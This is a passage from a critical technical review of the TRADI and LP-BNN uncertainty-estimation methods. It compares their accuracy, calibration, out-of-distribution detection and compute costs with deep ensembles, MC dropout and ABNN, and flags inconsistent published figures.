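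Franchi and colleagues justify the design mainly on practical grounds. They cite evidence that networks can learn well when training varies only hundreds to a few thousand independent quantities, and take BatchEnsemble's results as a further sign that a small random part is enough. A rank-1 BNN is more direct because it gives the entries of r and s their own distributions. Franchi and colleagues object that this takes too much memory, since its developers used eight specialised processor cores for one network on CIFAR-10. A distribution over 32 numbers takes less memory and is easier to train. These are good engineering reasons to prefer LP-BNN, but they don't establish that the sampled networks follow the true posterior. Testing that would require comparing them with near-exact samples like those of Izmailov and colleagues.

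### Does it train more reliably than a standard BNN?

To test stability, the team trained LP-BNN and a standard BNN on CIFAR-10 at five learning rates. Both used LeNet-5, a very small convolutional network, and trained for 80 passes through the data. The team counted a run as diverged if its loss became infinite.

| Learning rate | Standard BNN accuracy (%) | BNN diverged at pass | LP-BNN accuracy (%) | LP-BNN diverged at pass |
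|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.48 | 3 | 20.02 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 44.60 | 25 | 55.04 | never |
| 0.05 | 49.83 | 65 | 59.68 | never |
| 0.01 | 48.70 | never | 63.73 | never |
| 0.005 | 56.69 | never | 64.41 | never |

The standard BNN diverged at three rates and LP-BNN at one. LP-BNN was also at least 7.7 points more accurate at the four lower rates. These results are decent evidence that LP-BNN is easier to train than a BNN with noise on every weight, at least in a small network.

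The comparison with a standard BNN is weaker evidence that the VAE caused the result, which is the explanation Franchi and colleagues give. Most weights in LP-BNN have no noise of their own, and that alone could make training more stable. A rank-1 BNN would have been a more informative comparison. The standard BNN might also have done better with less initial noise. In the *probly* (2026) benchmark, where the BNN still treats weights as independent, each weight's distribution on CIFAR-10 starts with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Franchi's team does not report the initial noise of its BNN. Both methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so even lower rates would have been worth trying.

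### Do the members disagree?

An ensemble whose members all make the same mistakes is no better than one network. The team measured how much two members' mistakes differ with an error ratio, which is the number of images that exactly one of them gets wrong divided by the number that both get wrong. If there are 84 images that only one member gets wrong and 100 that both get wrong, the ratio is 0.84. A higher ratio means more varied mistakes.

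On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.98 for deep ensembles, 0.84 for LP-BNN and 0.59 for BatchEnsemble. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with added noise, blur and other damage, LP-BNN was slightly ahead of deep ensembles, at 0.45 against 0.42, and BatchEnsemble was at 0.27. LP-BNN was also close to deep ensembles and well above BatchEnsemble on two other measures of diversity.

The VAE seems to make the members more varied, which is the strongest support for adding it. The test does not show whether the variety comes from fresh noise in z or from larger trained differences between the four members. Drawing several networks from one member and comparing their errors would show which. Variety is also not valuable in itself, since members can differ by making new mistakes, and LP-BNN was less accurate than BatchEnsemble.

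### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the main classification tests, Franchi and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10, a large image network, three times with each method and averaged the results. The ensembles had four members. For OOD detection they used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The figures below are from the preprint. For every row except plain MC dropout, training included cutout, which hides random patches of the training images.

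| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | AUC, SVHN (%) | FPR95, SVHN (%) | ECE | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96.33 | 96.0 | 11.5 | 0.0207 | 32.98 | 0.617 |
| MC dropout | 95.95 | 91.3 | 28.2 | 0.0172 | 32.32 | 0.667 |
| MC dropout with cutout | 96.50 | 92.7 | 24.2 | 0.0117 | 32.35 | 0.640 |
| Deep ensembles | 96.74 | 98.0 | 7.1 | 0.0093 | 68.75 | 0.141 |
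| BatchEnsemble | 96.48 | 95.4 | 13.2 | 0.0167 | 71.67 | 0.193 |
| LP-BNN | 95.02 | 96.9 | 10.3 | 0.0094 | 69.51 | 0.120 |

LP-BNN was the least accurate method in the table, misclassifying about 500 of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 370 for the single network. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was 76.85%, compared with 80.19% for the single network and 82.29% for deep ensembles. Only MC dropout without cutout did worse, at 75.40%. The random noise and the compression to 32 latent values may both have lowered LP-BNN's accuracy.

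LP-BNN's confidence scores separated house numbers from familiar images more reliably than the single network's did, but its improvement was a little under half that of deep ensembles. MC dropout did worse at this than the single network, as it had on StreetHazards in the TRADI tests. The comparison with BatchEnsemble comes closest to isolating the VAE's contribution. LP-BNN's AUC was 1.5 points higher than BatchEnsemble's and its ECE was over 40% lower, but its accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

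Franchi and colleagues write that LP-BNN achieves state-of-the-art results for ECE, corrupted accuracy and corrupted ECE on CIFAR-10, and for corrupted accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their table fully supports only two of these four claims. LP-BNN had the lowest corrupted ECE on CIFAR-10, where its advantage came at the stronger levels of corruption, and the highest corrupted accuracy on CIFAR-100, though only by 47.80% to 47.44%. But on CIFAR-10, deep ensembles had a marginally lower ECE, and BatchEnsemble was two points more accurate on the corrupted images. Deep ensembles also had a lower corrupted ECE on CIFAR-100, at 0.198 against LP-BNN's 0.232. The phrase "competitive results across multiple metrics", from the abstract of the 2024 journal version, is a fairer description.

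The team also concludes from the corrupted images that LP-BNN handles aleatoric uncertainty well. But the networks were never trained on images with such corruption, and doing so would probably have improved their results. At least part of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the usual definition.

### An implausible gap on corrupted images

The single network and both versions of MC dropout scored about 33% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while all three ensembles scored about 70%. This gap is very unlikely to be real, though it would be the most impressive result in the table if it were.

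The individual members of the deep ensemble must have been far more accurate than 33% on the corrupted images. The ensemble averages four single networks, and averaging added only 0.4 points on undamaged images. The team's diversity figures are stronger evidence. If each member were right on 33% of the corrupted images, an error ratio of 0.42 would mean that the images one member got wrong and a second got right made up only about 12% of the whole test set. Even if the other three members each got a different 12% right, at least one of the four would be right on no more than about 68%. The ensemble scored 68.75%, so averaging would have to give the right answer nearly every time only one member was correct.

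Franchi and colleagues do not explain the gap. They probably tested the single network and MC dropout under different conditions from the ensembles, such as heavier damage or differently scaled images, or made an error in the evaluation. Two other single-network methods in the preprint's fuller table, DUQ and evidential deep learning, score between 60% and 69%. On CIFAR-100, the single network and plain MC dropout have the same corrupted accuracy, 19.33%, although they differ by almost five points on undamaged images, which looks like a copying mistake. The corrupted results are therefore usable, at most, for comparing the ensembles with one another.

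### Different figures in the code repository

Even the comparison between ensembles is uncertain, because the method's official code repository, giannifranchi's *LP_BNN*, lists different three-run averages for LP-BNN on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy of 94.76% and AUC of 96.7% are close to the preprint's, but ECE is 0.0148, not 0.0094, and corrupted ECE is 0.242, about twice the published 0.120.

Going by the repository's figures, LP-BNN would be clearly less well calibrated than deep ensembles on ordinary images, and worse than both deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble on corrupted ones. It would also lose its one clear lead over deep ensembles on CIFAR-10.

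But the repository's table has errors too. Its CIFAR-10 results for BatchEnsemble on corrupted images, an accuracy of 47.44% and an ECE of 0.2909, are the preprint's results for CIFAR-100. The 0.242 for LP-BNN could be a similar mix-up, since the preprint's CIFAR-100 value is 0.232. A mix-up like this doesn't explain the ECE of 0.0148, because the CIFAR-100 value is 0.0677. The 0.0148 may reflect variation between training runs. If so, three runs are too few to rank methods whose calibration errors differ by less than a percentage point.

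## How both methods fare against deep ensembles and MC dropout

In the LP-BNN paper, Franchi and colleagues compared TRADI and LP-BNN directly on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. They trained the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ three times with each method and averaged the results. They also tested deep ensembles, but not MC dropout.

The team tested two versions of LP-BNN, both with LP-BNN layers only in the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into a label for every pixel. The second version also replaces the decoder's batch normalisation with group normalisation (GN), which normalises each image separately and so works better with very small batches.

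| StreetHazards | mIoU (%) | AUC (%) | AUPR (%) | FPR95 (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 53.9 | 86.6 | 6.9 | 35.7 | 0.065 |
| TRADI | 52.5 | 87.4 | 6.9 | 38.3 | 0.063 |
| Deep ensembles | 55.6 | 87.9 | 8.3 | 30.3 | 0.053 |
| BatchEnsemble | 56.2 | 88.2 | 7.6 | 32.9 | 0.061 |
| LP-BNN | 54.5 | 88.3 | 7.2 | 32.6 | 0.052 |
| LP-BNN with GN | 56.1 | 89.1 | 7.4 | 30.0 | 0.059 |

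| BDD-Anomaly | mIoU (%) | AUC (%) | AUPR (%) | FPR95 (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 47.6 | 85.2 | 4.5 | 28.8 | 0.177 |
| TRADI | 44.3 | 84.8 | 4.5 | 36.9 | 0.166 |
| Deep ensembles | 51.1 | 84.8 | 5.2 | 28.6 | 0.142 |
| BatchEnsemble | 48.1 | 84.3 | 4.5 | 30.2 | 0.169 |
| LP-BNN | 49.0 | 85.3 | 4.5 | 29.5 | 0.172 |
| LP-BNN with GN | 47.2 | 85.5 | 5.8 | 28.7 | 0.162 |

On StreetHazards, LP-BNN with GN had a higher AUC than deep ensembles and almost the same FPR95. Deep ensembles had a higher AUPR, which better reflects how many alarms would be false when unfamiliar pixels are rare. On BDD-Anomaly, LP-BNN with GN had a higher AUC and AUPR, but deep ensembles were better calibrated and scored almost four points higher on mIoU.

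No other method in the test used group normalisation (GN), so part of that version's lead may come from GN rather than LP-BNN. Without GN, LP-BNN's AUC was about half a point higher than that of deep ensembles on each dataset, but its FPR95 was worse on both. Its AUC was 0.2 points higher than BatchEnsemble's on StreetHazards and one point higher on BDD-Anomaly, so adding the VAEs brought only a small improvement.

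Franchi and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for most metrics. If its two versions count as one method, LP-BNN had the best value in five of the ten columns, deep ensembles in four and BatchEnsemble in one.

TRADI did badly. On BDD-Anomaly, its mIoU was more than three points below the single network's, and its FPR95 was eight points worse. On StreetHazards, it improved AUC by 0.8 points, but its FPR95 and mIoU were again worse. It clearly beat the single network on both datasets only in calibration.

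The BDD-Anomaly test is too small to rank the methods on AUC. It has 361 images and two unfamiliar classes. All six AUC values lie within a range of 1.3 points, and even deep ensembles scored below the single network.

### Replacing PSPNet

The earlier TRADI tests on these datasets used a different network, PSPNet, and in those tests TRADI had a slightly better FPR95 than the single network. Franchi and colleagues replaced PSPNet because it combines predictions at several scales. They regard this as a form of ensembling inside one network, which can hide the benefit of an uncertainty method and may partly explain why a single PSPNet did so well. The concern is reasonable, though DeepLabv3+ also combines features from several scales.

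The choice of network mattered more than most of the uncertainty methods did. In the TRADI tests, a single PSPNet had an AUC of 88.7 on StreetHazards and 86.0 on BDD-Anomaly. With DeepLabv3+, only LP-BNN with GN did better on StreetHazards, and no method did as well on BDD-Anomaly. The single PSPNet also had a better FPR95 on both datasets than any method with DeepLabv3+. If the two sets of tests are comparable, a single PSPNet would have been a better choice for detecting unfamiliar objects than DeepLabv3+ with any of these methods.

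### Computing costs

Franchi and colleagues also compared the computing resources each method needs on StreetHazards, using four members or samples per method. The table gives these as multiples of what a single network needs.

| Method | Training time per epoch | Training memory | Time per test image | Test memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADI | ×1.18 | ×1.02 | ×4.0 | ×4.0 |
| BatchEnsemble | ×1.31 | ×1.11 | ×2.67 | ×2.18 |
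| LP-BNN | ×1.33 | ×1.11 | ×2.71 | ×2.18 |
| Deep ensembles | ×4.0 | ×4.0 | ×4.0 | ×4.0 |

TRADI takes the least time to train of the four methods, but it is no faster than deep ensembles at test time. LP-BNN is faster than deep ensembles in both training and testing. It probably saves time on each test image because its four ensemble members share the same encoder, so one pass through the encoder is enough for all four members. If so, using LP-BNN layers throughout the network would save less time.

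The memory figures overstate what deep ensembles need for training, because the four networks can be trained one after another with only enough working memory for one. The ensemble's 35,392 MiB for training is exactly four times the single network's figure and would not fit on the team's graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti with 11 GB, so the team probably calculated it instead of measuring it.

On CIFAR-10, training took 26.5 hours for LP-BNN and 52 hours for deep ensembles, or about 13 hours per ensemble member. LP-BNN therefore took about twice as long to train as one member. It still took about half as long as the full ensemble, but this saving is smaller than the street-scene ratio suggests.

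### The 2024 re-test

Franchi and Bursuc tested LP-BNN again in *Make Me a BNN* (2024), a paper with Laurent and other colleagues about a newer method, ABNN. As in the original LP-BNN test, they trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The ensembles had three members.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | AUC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Training (hours) |
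|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.4 | 0.200 | 0.029 | 93.2 | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| MC dropout | 95.7 | 0.138 | 0.006 | 93.5 | 12.8 | 4.2 |
| Deep ensembles | 95.8 | 0.143 | 0.013 | 96.0 | 12.5 | 16.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.6 | 0.206 | 0.027 | 92.5 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| LP-BNN | 95.1 | 0.249 | 0.029 | 91.2 | 29.5 | 23.3 |
| ABNN | 95.3 | 0.146 | 0.011 | 94.6 | 16.3 | 5.0 |

LP-BNN came last on accuracy, NLL, AUC and FPR95, and took longer to train than deep ensembles. The gap in training time may be larger than reported, because the 16.6 hours given for deep ensembles is about four times the single network's 4.2, while three members should take 12.6.

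This result contradicts the main argument for LP-BNN, that it comes close to deep ensembles with fewer computing resources. It also reverses the original comparison with MC dropout, in which LP-BNN's AUC was about four points higher.

The re-test also covered ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100, which gives four combinations of network and dataset. MC dropout had a lower NLL and ECE than LP-BNN in all four, and a higher AUC in three. LP-BNN did best with WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where it beat deep ensembles on AUC (70.1 to 67.9) and ECE (0.070 to 0.229), but MC dropout beat both methods, with an AUC of 80.1 and an ECE of 0.012. The training for that combination used heavy augmentation and softened labels, which lower a network's confidence, and averaging several such networks can make the combined prediction underconfident.

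Differences of a point or two may be due to chance. When Franchi and colleagues trained several individual ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, the networks' AUC had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If WideResNet's AUC varies as much, LP-BNN's score of two points below the single network is weak evidence that it performs worse, but its score of almost five points below deep ensembles is stronger evidence.

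### Why did LP-BNN do so much worse?

The smaller ensemble can explain little of the drop in AUC between the original test and the re-test. The AUC of a single network fell by 2.8 points, while that of deep ensembles, which had one fewer member in the re-test, fell by only 2.0. LP-BNN's fell by 5.7 points.

Data augmentation better explains the part of the fall that the methods share. The original training used cutout and 250 passes through the data, while the re-test used only horizontal flips and 200 passes. But this doesn't explain why LP-BNN lost twice as much as the single network, especially since its accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

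The weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also differed. The original test used 0.0001 for the shared weights and zero for the fast weights r and s, while the re-test lists a single value of 0.0005. If this value also applied to r and s, it may have disturbed these vectors, which distinguish the ensemble members. The amount of latent noise is another possible cause. The 2024 team trained its models with the Torch-Uncertainty library. If the team kept the library's very low default noise, LP-BNN should have behaved much like BatchEnsemble, and their AUC values in the re-test are indeed close.

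Training may have taken so long because each batch was copied for every member, so that each one trained on all the data. The original LP-BNN instead divided each batch between the members. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, also copied the batches, using four members and a smaller network. BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for deep ensembles and 15 for a single network.

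However, repeated batches cannot fully explain the training time. With ResNet-50, LP-BNN took 17.2 hours to train with three members, about ten times the 1.7 hours for a single network. Repeated batches also would not explain the poor detection of house numbers, because training each member on more data should help. Identifying the cause would require a test that changes one setting at a time. Until someone runs one, LP-BNN's advantage on CIFAR-10 appears to depend on details of the training.

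### ABNN and the repeated street-scene results

ABNN (adaptable Bayesian neural network) starts from an already trained network. A normalisation layer rescales each signal h to (h − mean)/σ × γ + β, where γ and β are trainable. ABNN replaces γ with γ(1 + 0.01ε), where ε is fresh standard normal noise, and fine-tunes only γ and β. Fine-tuning took five passes through the data on CIFAR-10. The team fine-tuned three or four copies from the same starting point and made them differ by increasing the weight of randomly chosen classes in each copy's loss. The final prediction averages over the copies and several noise samples from each.

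The noise itself has little effect. One can measure disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is zero if they all agree. On familiar images it was about 0.0001 for ABNN and 0.14 for a standard BNN. The team instead stresses that ABNN's disagreement rose almost fourfold on unfamiliar images, while the BNN's rose by less than a third. ABNN still beat LP-BNN on every score in the table above and took less than a quarter of the time to train.

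On the street-scene datasets StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, the 2024 paper's figures for TRADI, LP-BNN, the single network and deep ensembles are identical to those in the LP-BNN paper, so they are not a second test of TRADI or LP-BNN. The 2024 table also leaves out LP-BNN with GN. ABNN therefore appears to have the best AUC on StreetHazards, at 88.4, although LP-BNN with GN had reached 89.1.

The paper adds results on MUAD, a synthetic set of driving scenes by day and night with 3,420 training images, but does not test TRADI or LP-BNN on it. Deep ensembles beat the single network on all five scores, with an AUC of 87.1 against 86.2, and MC dropout did worse than the single network on all five.

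MC dropout doesn't always do badly on street scenes, though. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, trained a different segmentation network, U-Net, on MUAD. MC dropout raised AUC from 81.3 to 83.2 and lowered FPR95 from 57.2 to 49.3, but it also lowered mIoU by almost three points. Deep ensembles had a higher AUC, 84.0, but a worse FPR95, 51.4. TRADI's large lead over MC dropout on StreetHazards may therefore be due as much to how poorly MC dropout suited the network used there as to TRADI itself.

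### Adoption and related research

The figures for TRADI and LP-BNN all come from teams that include Franchi and Bursuc, so they cannot show whether other researchers would get the same results. Franchi also co-wrote the paper on the Torch-Uncertainty library with Lafage and colleagues. The library includes LP-BNN, which makes the method easy to try, but the paper merely cites TRADI, grouping it with SWAG as a way of refining a posterior. The paper's image-classification and segmentation benchmarks leave out both methods, so LP-BNN's inclusion in the library is not evidence that it performs well.

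The recent outside studies below test only methods related to TRADI and LP-BNN, though other groups may have re-run the two methods themselves in less visible work. For LP-BNN, which builds on BatchEnsemble, the most relevant question is whether BatchEnsemble produces members that really differ.

Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members of a BatchEnsemble differ very little from one another. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each method. BatchEnsemble's accuracy was 93.8%, slightly below the single network's 94.1%, and deep ensembles reached 95.2%. Disagreement between members was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble, 0.022 for MC dropout and 0.037 for deep ensembles. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights.

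Zamyatin and colleagues also tried a version of BatchEnsemble that could vary the weights in convolutional layers more freely. Disagreement rose to 0.010 and AUC on house numbers rose from 88.8 to 91.1, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points. In the original LP-BNN results, LP-BNN also had better detection but lower accuracy than BatchEnsemble. More varied members seem to improve detection of unfamiliar images but reduce accuracy on familiar ones.

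The study used a fairly small network and only 75 passes through the data, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their results and Wen and colleagues' better ones to scale. LP-BNN's members also made more varied mistakes than BatchEnsemble's in Franchi's diversity test, so the finding may not carry over to LP-BNN.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that on tables and time series, BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates matched those of deep ensembles and beat those of MC dropout. Its members still disagreed less than those of deep ensembles. When the test data for Californian house prices lay outside the training range, the part of the variance due to disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for deep ensembles. Even so, the two methods had similar prediction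 errors and NLL.

The closest evidence for TRADI comes from methods that, like it, sample weights around one trained solution. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained each of their networks 30 times, then added SWAG and other local approximations to them. They ranked five approaches from best (1) to worst (5) by the log probability each gave to test data. With one network, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 4.6 for the plain network. With ensembles of 20, the plain version ranked better, at 2.2 compared with 3.1 for SWAG. The Bayesian versions did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but often did worse on familiar data.

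These results support TRADI's general aim, since sampling around one solution helps most when a network can be trained only once. They don't support choosing TRADI over SWAG, which did much better on CIFAR-10 in the TRADI paper's test.

Like LP-BNN, *Stochastic Weight Sharing for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes weights through a smaller distribution. It uses a small set of Gaussians to train large BNNs and reports about 50 times fewer parameters, with accuracy and uncertainty estimates comparable to the state of the art.

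### Different weights, same function

A more basic objection applies to almost every method that puts a distribution on weights. Many different weight settings compute exactly the same function, but the usual approximations give them different probabilities. Søren Hauberg of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) set out this objection in *Bayesian deep learning*, a DTU lecture for PhD students in August 2026.

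A network that multiplies its input x by w_1 and then by w_2 computes 6x whether its weights (w_1, w_2) are (2, 3) or (1, 6). A narrow Gaussian centred on (2, 3) assigns very low probability density to (1, 6), although the data cannot favour one over the other. Hauberg argues that the problem grows with the size of the network, because a larger share of the possible weight changes then leaves the function unchanged.

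Hauberg's objection also applies to TRADI and LP-BNN, though Hauberg discusses neither. In LP-BNN, doubling r and halving s leaves a member's weights unchanged. If the VAE's output r̂ doubles as well, the sampled networks also stay the same, but the reconstruction term ‖r − r̂‖² is four times as large. The loss therefore favours some descriptions of the same network over others.

Doubling all the weights just before a BatchNorm layer leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the gradients of those weights. At the same learning rate, the training steps are then half as large, and so are the standard deviations that TRADI derives from them. The noise relative to the weights is therefore only a quarter as large.

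Hauberg's group proposes sampling only weight changes that leave the network's predictions on the training data unchanged. The sampled networks agree on the training data but can disagree elsewhere. In the group's tests, which included an image network with 28 million weights, this improved OOD detection without affecting results on familiar data. Even so, Hauberg told the students that "we currently do not recommend our own stuff" and advised them to be sceptical of anyone selling a solution.

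Franchi and Aldea know the problem of symmetries in the posteriors of BNNs, having co-written a 2024 paper on it. One could defend TRADI and LP-BNN by arguing that only the predictions matter, so the sampled networks are useful if they disagree on unfamiliar inputs and agree on familiar ones, however their weights are described. But anyone who argues this gives up the claim that the amount of noise follows from the data, and can judge both methods only by their test results.
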